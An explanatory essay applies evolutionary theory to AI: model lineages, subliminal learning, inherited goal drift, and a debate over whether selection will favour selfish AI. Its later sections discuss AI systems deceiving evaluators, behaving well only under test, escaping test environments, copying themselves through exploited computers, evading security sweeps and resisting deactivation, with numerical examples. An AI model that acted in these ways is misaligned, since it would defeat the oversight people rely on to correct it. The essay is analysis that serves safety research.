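Fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once, yet the model usually still works, because training adjusts the weights towards better performance. Random errors in as many weights would almost certainly ruin the model. Models with the same structure can also be merged, most simply by averaging their matching weights. Like sex in organisms, merging can bring together changes that arose in separate lines.

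Designers may add random mutation on purpose. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, studied groups of prediction models whose coefficients kept changing at random. In a stable environment, the changes made predictions worse on average. After about 80% of unpredictable shifts in the environment, however, the best model came from the mutated group. The tests used simple artificial data, so the results may not apply to large models. They suggest that designers could use mutation to restore some of the variation that accurate copying removes.

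### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers share models on the website Hugging Face and build new ones from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used records of 1.86 million models to trace which came from which. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long.

The study treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. It measured how alike two models were by comparing the terms in their metadata, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent.

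Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling, because both siblings would have changed. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. For example, the developers of two child models might both replace the parent's restrictive licence with the same permissive one.

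The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the model's listed task, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23%. Most changes followed a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences, broadly from restrictive to more open, that matched 84% of the changes between them, and a similar order for tasks that matched 95% of changes. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", although genetic drift has no preferred direction.

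These trends describe how children differ from their parents, which is transmission. They don't show that models with open licences have more offspring, which would be selection.

The study also measured labels rather than weights. A developer can change a model's labels, such as its licence, without changing its behaviour, or the reverse, so the 15% is not comparable to a per-copy error rate. Software that fills in the same tags automatically may also explain some of the likeness between siblings. The study is good evidence that people change how they license and describe models in consistent directions, but weaker evidence about changes in the models themselves.

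### Traits that pass through distillation

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Hintze's child model lost much of its parent's knowledge this way. A student can also gain traits that nobody meant to pass on, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered and named *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how to test for it:

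1. Researchers prompt a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers or chess moves.
3. They remove any answer that refers to owls, even subtly.
4. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining answers.

For comparison, a second copy trains on answers from a model that never had the prompt. The first copy can come to prefer owls even though its training data did not mention them.

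According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a direction in its internal activity that pushes its answers towards the trait, and this direction lines up with the teacher's. The effect occurs mainly when both models have the same starting weights, which suggests that the teacher's answers contain traces specific to the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects.

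Developers therefore do not fully control what a student inherits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering the training data by meaning may not be enough. It is also unclear how long such traits would last in a lineage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends studying whether they persist through repeated distillation.

### Goal drift without retraining

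An agent's goals can drift even if its weights stay the same. The *Technical Report* (2025) by Arike and colleagues found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their instructions during long tasks in which they had to adapt and faced pressure to do something else.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these tests with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, under pressure from news and messages to put the environment first. The drift score ranged from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that did not). Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

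The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with the record of its actions in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, most models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held.

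These models had correct instructions and unchanged weights, so the drift came from the record they inherited. The stock-trading tests used ten runs per condition, and the effect varied in a second simulation, set in an emergency room. These tests do not measure how often inherited records would cause drift in real use.

Agents that learn from their own work face a similar risk. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that training a model on its own output could make it less safe, even when the output contained nothing explicitly harmful. Changes to an agent's workflow could also make it less safe, including a seemingly harmless step that combined several answers. The paper proposes a short round of safety training afterwards.

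### Harris's model of self-designing AI

An AI system that designs its successor can change far more than fine-tuning does. Harris represents the possible designs as a tree in which each program has one or more possible successors and a fixed probability of producing each. The process never returns to an earlier point in the tree, whereas genetic mutations are roughly reversible.

The program determines what it proposes, but people decide how much computing power its offspring receive, which is the program's fitness. The next generation is the amount of each program multiplied by its fitness, then divided among its offspring according to their probabilities.

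The model does not assume that fit programs design fit successors. Fitness can therefore fall, as in the earlier example of a single line in which each program is worse than the last. Selection can't prevent this if every available successor is worse than its parent.

In the long run, the success of a program's descendants matters more than its own fitness. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, its *lineage exponent* is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. This is the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, the square root of 4 × 1, so it eventually outgrows a lineage whose average fitness stays at 1.9.

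Suppose three programs, A, B and C, have fitness 3, 2 and 1. A always designs B, B always designs C, and C only copies itself. A population that starts with A has a mean fitness of 3, then 2, then 1 in every later generation. A is the fittest program, but its lineage exponent is only 1, because all its descendants from the second generation onwards are C.

Now suppose that 10% of the offspring of A and B are *locked* copies, which have the same fitness as their parent and can only copy themselves. One unit of A produces 0.3 units of locked A and 2.7 of B. In the next generation, the locked A grows to 0.9 units, while B produces 0.54 units of locked B and 4.86 of C.

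| Generation | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean fitness | Mean fitness without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 2.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 14% | 9% | 77% | 1.37 | 1 |
| 4 | 54% | 14% | 32% | 2.21 | 1 |
| 6 | 84% | 10% | 6% | 2.79 | 1 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.98 | 1 |

Mean fitness still falls at first, but the locked copies of A triple in every generation and eventually take over. Harris proves more generally that if every program has at least some fixed chance of making a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches the highest value the tree allows. A fixed chance of having an equally fit child is not enough, because most of that child's offspring may be less fit.

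Locked copies must stay the same indefinitely, and near-perfect copying makes this realistic. Accurate copying can therefore help selection in a lineage that redesigns itself, because it preserves the best designs found so far.

### Selection for deception

Harris also considers programs that can gain resources by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real ability and one from deception. He also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has a fixed chance of making a locked copy. Under these assumptions, selection drives both parts towards their highest possible values.

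Suppose ability adds at most 2 to fitness and deception at most 1. The most able honest program has a fitness of 2, while an equally able program that is as deceptive as possible has a fitness of 3. In each generation, the honest program's numbers fall by a third relative to the deceptive program's.

This result depends on deception gaining programs more resources. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut off their resources, selection would favour honesty. The result could also differ if better deceivers were worse at useful work. Harris suggests allocating resources by automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving people, but programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

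The model leaves out merging, communication between programs, and people's reactions to what the programs do. It also assumes that people control the computing power, so it would not cover programs that obtained their own. Even if nearly every program reaches the highest fitness, a single bad one could still do great damage.

### Preserving a goal for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for AI systems to keep the same goals over very long periods. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such systems could pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper does not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

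Written rules often do not settle new cases, and their authors may no longer be alive to ask. The institution could instead store an AI system that had learned the goal in detail and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling. Error-correcting codes would protect the stored system from small faults, and backups in many places would protect it from larger accidents.

Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the institution replaces any lost site by the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10⁻²⁰ for any given year and about 10⁻¹⁴ over a million years. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would then be likely to destroy every copy.

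Forethought cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization this century. At that rate, such a disaster would happen about once every million years on average. The argument therefore also requires AI systems to survive disasters that people would not, for example by using nuclear power when dust blocks the Sun. To deal with attacks, it assumes that the institution has no serious military or economic rivals.

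A system's goals may change even if its files stay intact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction makes computers store data and run programs correctly, but does not prevent changes that result from correct processing. A useful system has to learn about the world, and learning may alter its goals if they are mixed in with its other knowledge, as people's seem to be. The meaning of a goal can also shift. An instruction to protect a country's citizens could remain intact for a million years while the system's idea of who counts as a citizen changed.

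They consider their argument about preserving information solid but are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful to a goal. They also note that some variation would remain even without copying errors, because different systems would work in different settings and receive different inputs.

### Resetting, voting and testing

One remedy Forethought suggests is to reset each system frequently to an earlier state that has passed its tests. A hash can confirm that the restored file is exact, so resetting reliably removes any drift in the weights, but it also removes useful knowledge. If the restored system recovers that knowledge from its predecessor's records, the drift may come back too, as it did in the tests by Menon and colleagues. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes giving different summaries to several fresh copies and comparing their conclusions.

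Redundancy can help with decisions as well as storage. If each of five systems independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, a majority vote will be wrong less than 1% of the time. As with stored files, though, voting does not protect against a shared fault, such as a misleading argument that persuades all five. Systems trained differently are less likely to share a fault like this than copies of one model.

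Earlier versions can also test later ones by questioning them, checking their reasoning or placing them in simulated situations. But simulating years of experience is expensive, and a drifted system could behave well until it met an input the testers could not produce. Forethought therefore recommends close supervision whenever an unfamiliar input appears, and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings. Nobody knows whether such tools will be good enough for the most advanced systems.

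An earlier version may also detect a change but be unable to tell whether it is a fault or a reasonable response to new information. An institution that treated every disagreement as drift would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their values. In the extreme case, it could stop research and ban any argument that might change its goals. Forethought considers this the easiest way to achieve stability over millions of years, but the institution would lose much of its ability to adapt.

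Testing is even harder when systems design more capable successors, because the older systems may not understand the new designs. Forethought suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and assigning several testers to it. That would slow development and might not work over many generations.

All these remedies also require someone to control every copy. They seem practical for systems that do short, familiar tasks within one organization. If a replicator has spread beyond its owner's reach, nobody can reset or test it, and accurate copying will preserve whatever changes it has acquired.

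## Will natural selection shape self-replicating AI? The argument and its limits

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that put their own spread ahead of human interests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher that appeared in April 2026, give a similar warning. Neither paper numbers its premises, but the argument needs four:

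1. AI systems will differ from one another, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits.
2. People will not control which systems spread.
3. Selection will be strong enough, and last long enough, to change AI systems substantially.
4. Selection will favour selfish traits.

If all four hold, the most influential AI systems will eventually be selfish. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill other males' cubs so that the mothers will mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

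### Variation, heredity and spread

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users will adapt AI systems to different jobs, which will create variation. New systems may be copies, modified versions or imitations of old ones, and they inherit traits from them in each case. Even models trained from scratch resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, data and training methods. People will also copy some systems more than others.

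Accurate copying does little to weaken this premise. It removes accidental variation, but the variation Hendrycks describes comes almost entirely from deliberate changes by people and AI systems. Accurate copying also strengthens heredity, because an exact copy of a weights file preserves every trait stored in the weights, including any the developers failed to notice.

The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that even web browsers meet them. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. Nobody expects browsers to seek power, so knowing that AI meets the conditions is not enough to predict what kind of AI will spread.

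In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop this objection using Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring differ from their parents in small, undirected ways, copying is accurate but not perfect, and small changes usually have small effects on fitness. Most computer viruses are marginal cases, because they multiply without any source of variation.

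AI development is also far from typical. Engineers make large changes at once, with some idea of what the changes will do. They also borrow freely from rival systems, which mixes lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less influence under these conditions. But borrowing can speed adaptation by letting one system combine improvements that arose in several others.

### Breeders and ecosystems

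Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without anyone directing it. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers already use the breeder method when they vary a model or its prompt, test the variants and keep the best.

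Boudry and Friederich compare the breeder scenario to domestication. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

Domestication meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does, but it can produce the opposite traits. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks proves AI will undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection in the wild. This criticism seems right. Hendrycks can still argue that people will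 lose control of AI reproduction, but he needs separate evidence for that.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can copy themselves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites preprints reporting that current systems have replicated without an explicit prompt and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. But copying a weights file produces no variation, so such a population could grow without evolving until a person or one of the systems changed a copy.

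In *What Does AI Want?*, a reader of Boudry brought up a recent case in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of control, but it would become an ecosystem scenario only if escaped systems kept reproducing and passed on the traits that helped them reproduce.

### Losing control without an escape

People could lose control of AI systems without any of them escaping. In the scenario that Hendrycks considers realistic, companies at first check their agents' work carefully, but after months without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save time. Firms that keep checking fall behind. No company decides the outcome for the whole industry, even though each still chooses its own agents.

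Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results nobody wanted, but deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators enforce standards. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. These examples show that the outcome depends on what customers and regulators reward. They are less reassuring where the buyer does not bear the harm, as when a company could profit from an AI agent that cheats someone else.

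*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the April paper, describes another way breeding could fail. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that do not help them escape, such as more milk or wool. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be better at deceiving them. Selecting for usefulness could therefore weaken the developers' control, which domestication depends on.

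Müller and colleagues also argue that rare failures are hard to find because developers have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour. If a model does something disastrous in one situation in a million, a hundred thousand random tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses.

Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. That is true, but traditional breeding also had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Another important difference is that a dog cannot work out what its breeder is testing for, whereas an AI system that understands its situation might behave well only during tests.

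Boudry and Friederich doubt that even an escape would lead to blind selection, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, choosing which features to keep. But planning within each lineage would not stop selection among lineages, just as planning by businesses does not stop many of them from failing. If a hundred AI lineages each designed their successors carefully, those whose designs spread faster would still become more common, even if none of them had planned that outcome.

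### When imperfect control selects for escape

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the stronger claim that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems evade that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in this way. The April paper therefore recommends complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

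The claim depends on heritable variation. Suppose a million unauthorized copies of an AI agent multiply tenfold between sweeps by a security program, and each sweep deletes 99% of them. If the copies are identical, their number falls by 90% each cycle, and after six cycles about one is left. The copies that survive a sweep do so by luck and are no better at hiding than the rest, so the next sweep works just as well.

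Now suppose 100 of the original copies differ in a way that lets 20% of them survive each sweep. Their number doubles every cycle, reaching about 6,400 after six cycles. By then the sweeps have removed almost all the ordinary copies, so the initially rare type makes up nearly the whole population.

Accurate copying therefore makes imperfect control much safer, as long as the copies start out the same and nobody changes them. It offers less protection if the agents can rewrite themselves to avoid detection. Location can also act like an inherited trait. If some copies run on computers that the security program never scans, and put their offspring on the same computers, that group will keep growing even though its files are identical to those of the other copies.

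Central control also leaves open the question of who corrects the controller. One suggestion in the online discussion *Deconfusing AI and evolution* is that redundancy might keep a controller unchanged. Von Neumann showed that redundancy can deal with hardware faults, but it would also preserve the controller's goal if that goal were badly chosen.

Regulators would also have to recognize when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds and for assessments of the whole system around a model, not just the model. Based on the sweep example, regulators could measure how many copies appear without a person's approval, how long they last, and whether changes that help one copy survive turn up in its offspring.

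The two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. Boudry objects that applying this principle often means ignoring what is lost by giving up a useful technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because he agrees that a few million generations of competition could produce something dangerous.

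### Are limited resources enough?

Yudkowsky's essay on corporations and nanodevices, which earlier sections discussed, begins with a claim by Perry Metzger that natural selection will continue indefinitely. Metzger argues that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, so trying to end evolution would be like trying to abolish gravity. Yudkowsky answers that much more is necessary before selection can build anything complex. He lists these conditions:

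- entities that replicate;
- substantial differences in their characteristics;
- substantial differences in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting connection between the characteristics and reproduction;
- accurate inheritance over many generations;
- frequent replacement of a large part of the population;
- many repetitions of the whole process.

Yudkowsky argues that corporations barely evolve, even though they compete for limited resources and unsuccessful ones go bankrupt, because a new company inherits little from the one it came from. Much of a company's character depends on its leaders, who cannot divide in two. He also gives the example of stars. Those that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but a long-lived star does not make future stars last longer.

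A simple formula shows why inheritance matters so much. Suppose selection improves the parents' average on some trait by an amount S in every generation, and offspring keep a fraction h of their parents' total advantage over a fixed baseline. The improvement eventually levels off at

hS / (1 − h).

If offspring keep half of the advantage, the total gain never exceeds one generation's worth of selection. If they keep 99%, it can reach 99 generations' worth. Exact copying removes this limit, but the variation then runs out unless something else renews it.

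Hendrycks says that evolution by natural selection applies as long as each generation of AI systems bears some resemblance to the last. Some resemblance is enough for selection to occur, but not for its effects to accumulate. A model trained from scratch may inherit an architecture and some data but lose much of what distinguished its predecessor. Copying the weights comes far closer to meeting Yudkowsky's condition.

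Programs could also meet the condition of frequent replacement, since people and other programs can delete them at any time. The connection between traits and reproduction may be less stable. Customers might favour an agent that writes good software this year and a cheaper one next year. If preferences keep shifting, changes that help in one generation may be useless a few generations later.

### Sorting designs and building new ones

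Metzger and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Competition between existing designs can make one of them dominant, even when copying is perfect. But evolving a complicated new feature usually takes many successive changes, each spreading before the next arises.

Suppose an AI system needs ten features to survive outside its owner's control, and each occurs independently in one design in ten. Among a million designs, the chance that any has all ten is about 1 in 10,000. The best will probably have seven. If the designs only make exact copies of themselves, and each extra feature helps, selection can spread designs with seven features but cannot add the other three.

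If new variation keeps arising, selection can start from that design and add an eighth feature, then a ninth, then a tenth. This works only if each addition is useful on its own. A designer who understood all ten features could combine them at once, and merging models might also combine some of them.

This distinction supports Hendrycks's argument. In organisms, natural selection had to build eyes, brains and instincts from almost nothing. AI developers build complex abilities through training, so selection would not have to create a capacity for planning or deception. It might only have to act on systems that already had one.

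Boudry and Friederich say that a deception scenario is Darwinian only if selfishness builds up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. That requirement is too strict. If ten companies release finished agents and the least scrupulous agent displaces the others, selection has changed the population even though no new trait has evolved. A single altered part can also be dangerous without further evolution, as in the earlier case of a machine that loses its stop circuit.

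How much sorting can happen depends on what counts as a generation. Hendrycks expects that AI generations could eventually take minutes, so millions or billions would pass in a human lifetime. The fast type in the earlier example took about 50 generations to become the majority. That would take about two days for agents that copied themselves every hour, but 25 years for commercial models that developers replaced every six months.

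Stronger selection in markets can make up for slow generations. If one kind of model gained users twice as fast as the others in each six-month generation, it would grow from 1% to about half of the market in a little over three years. That is fast enough to matter, but it allows only about seven rounds of selection in which anything new could evolve.

### Exact copiers against lineages that vary

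If variation is useful, a population of machines that copy themselves exactly might eventually lose to one that makes errors. The outcome depends on how much harm the errors do before a useful one appears.

Suppose a population is held at a million machines, and at first half of them copy themselves exactly while the other half make random changes that ruin 1% of their copies. Without any helpful changes, only about one of the varying machines would be left after 1,400 generations. Before then, they would make about 69 million copies, each of which could contain an improvement.

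Say that an improvement lets a machine reproduce 3% faster. After the 1% loss, its carriers gain about 2% per generation on the exact copiers, so by the 2s formula each new improvement has about a 4% chance of founding a lasting line. The varying group's chance of winning is then:

| Copies with an improvement | One million machines | One billion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 94% | almost certain |
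| 1 in 10 million | 24% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.03% | 24% |

Exact copiers therefore tend to win when populations are small or improvements are rare. Hintze's frozen populations fit this pattern, because the mutating models lost many offspring and seldom produced a better controller. But in very large populations, machines that vary can win even when improvements are very rare.

These figures assume a stable environment, which favours exact copiers. Suppose instead that every copy of an AI agent gets onto new computers through the same security flaw, and that the flaw is then repaired. The repair would stop all the exact copiers at once, while a varied population might include a few that could use another route. Identical copies are therefore easier to defend against.

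A lineage could also vary by design instead of at random. It could copy itself exactly most of the time, design occasional changes, and test each one before letting it multiply. Most failed designs would then take up some testing time instead of eliminating a steady share of its offspring. Such a lineage could beat both the exact copiers and the random mutators if its designs were good enough and its tests reliable. Exact copiers could also catch up by adopting an improved file from a competitor. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summary, AI systems could likewise inherit what they learn and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations.

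Accurate copying is therefore unlikely to be a lasting weakness for AI replicators that can redesign themselves. It would be more serious for simple programs that copy a fixed file and have no one to update them.

### Does selection favour selfishness?

Hendrycks argues that agents with fewer scruples will have more options. An agent instructed never to break the law must give up some profitable actions, while one that only has to avoid getting caught can take them. The second agent may behave like the first most of the time and still do better overall. For similar reasons, he expects successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation.

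The opposing argument is that AI systems spread by being useful. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems to die out if they fail to do what people want and to multiply if they serve people slightly better. Developers will also try to remove systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Under these conditions, selection could favor obedience.

Hendrycks has two good answers. The first is that people reward systems for appearing useful as well as for being useful, and it may be hard to tell the two apart. In Harris's model, selection similarly favours both ability and deception when each brings more resources. The second is that there are many developers, and if some build considerate agents, others can build ruthless ones that outcompete them.

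The strength of the first answer depends on how often people detect deception. Suppose deceptive systems make 5% more copies per generation than honest ones, but people remove any they catch. If people catch 10%, the deceptive type leaves 0.945 copies for each copy of an honest one and declines. If they catch 2%, it leaves 1.029 and spreads. The two types break even at a detection rate of just under 5%. Better deceivers could gain more and get caught less, so a test that works on one generation may fail on the next.

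The second answer depends on what buyers want. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army might want highly lethal AI. In such cases the danger comes from what the breeder wants. Rules that bind every developer would help more than good intentions among a few developers.

Boudry's deeper objection is that today's AI systems have no interests to serve. Genes can be metaphorically "selfish" because their effects influence how common they become. He argues that a language model's success at deceiving a user does not affect how much it propagates, so what looks like deception only imitates human behaviour.

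This is probably right about a single conversation, but it is too strong as a general claim. If developers build new models from the ones that users and evaluators rate highly, a habit of misleading evaluators can affect which models have successors. Training could produce this habit by accident, even in a model with no wish to survive, and selection could then make it more common. This also answers Boudry and Friederich's objection that the deception argument is circular because a system would have to be selfish before it tried to hide its selfishness.

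None of this shows that commercial competition will produce AI systems with an animal-like drive to survive. Such a drive would probably take a long period of selection for survival itself. Boudry and Friederich agree that it would be likely if AI systems competed for resources and reproduced on their own for many generations. They set aside the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay running and acquire resources, because that argument does not depend on natural selection.

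Even in an ecosystem scenario, the outcome is uncertain. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less deadly over time. But these tendencies are not laws of evolution, and they are weaker when a parasite does not need its host. AI replicators would lose by destroying people only as long as they needed people to run power stations and make chips.

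Selfish behaviour does not require great intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summary gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent animals. It also warns that any efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later take resources that people need. A system that copies itself exactly could do this without evolving, if its design let it keep multiplying and nobody could stop it.
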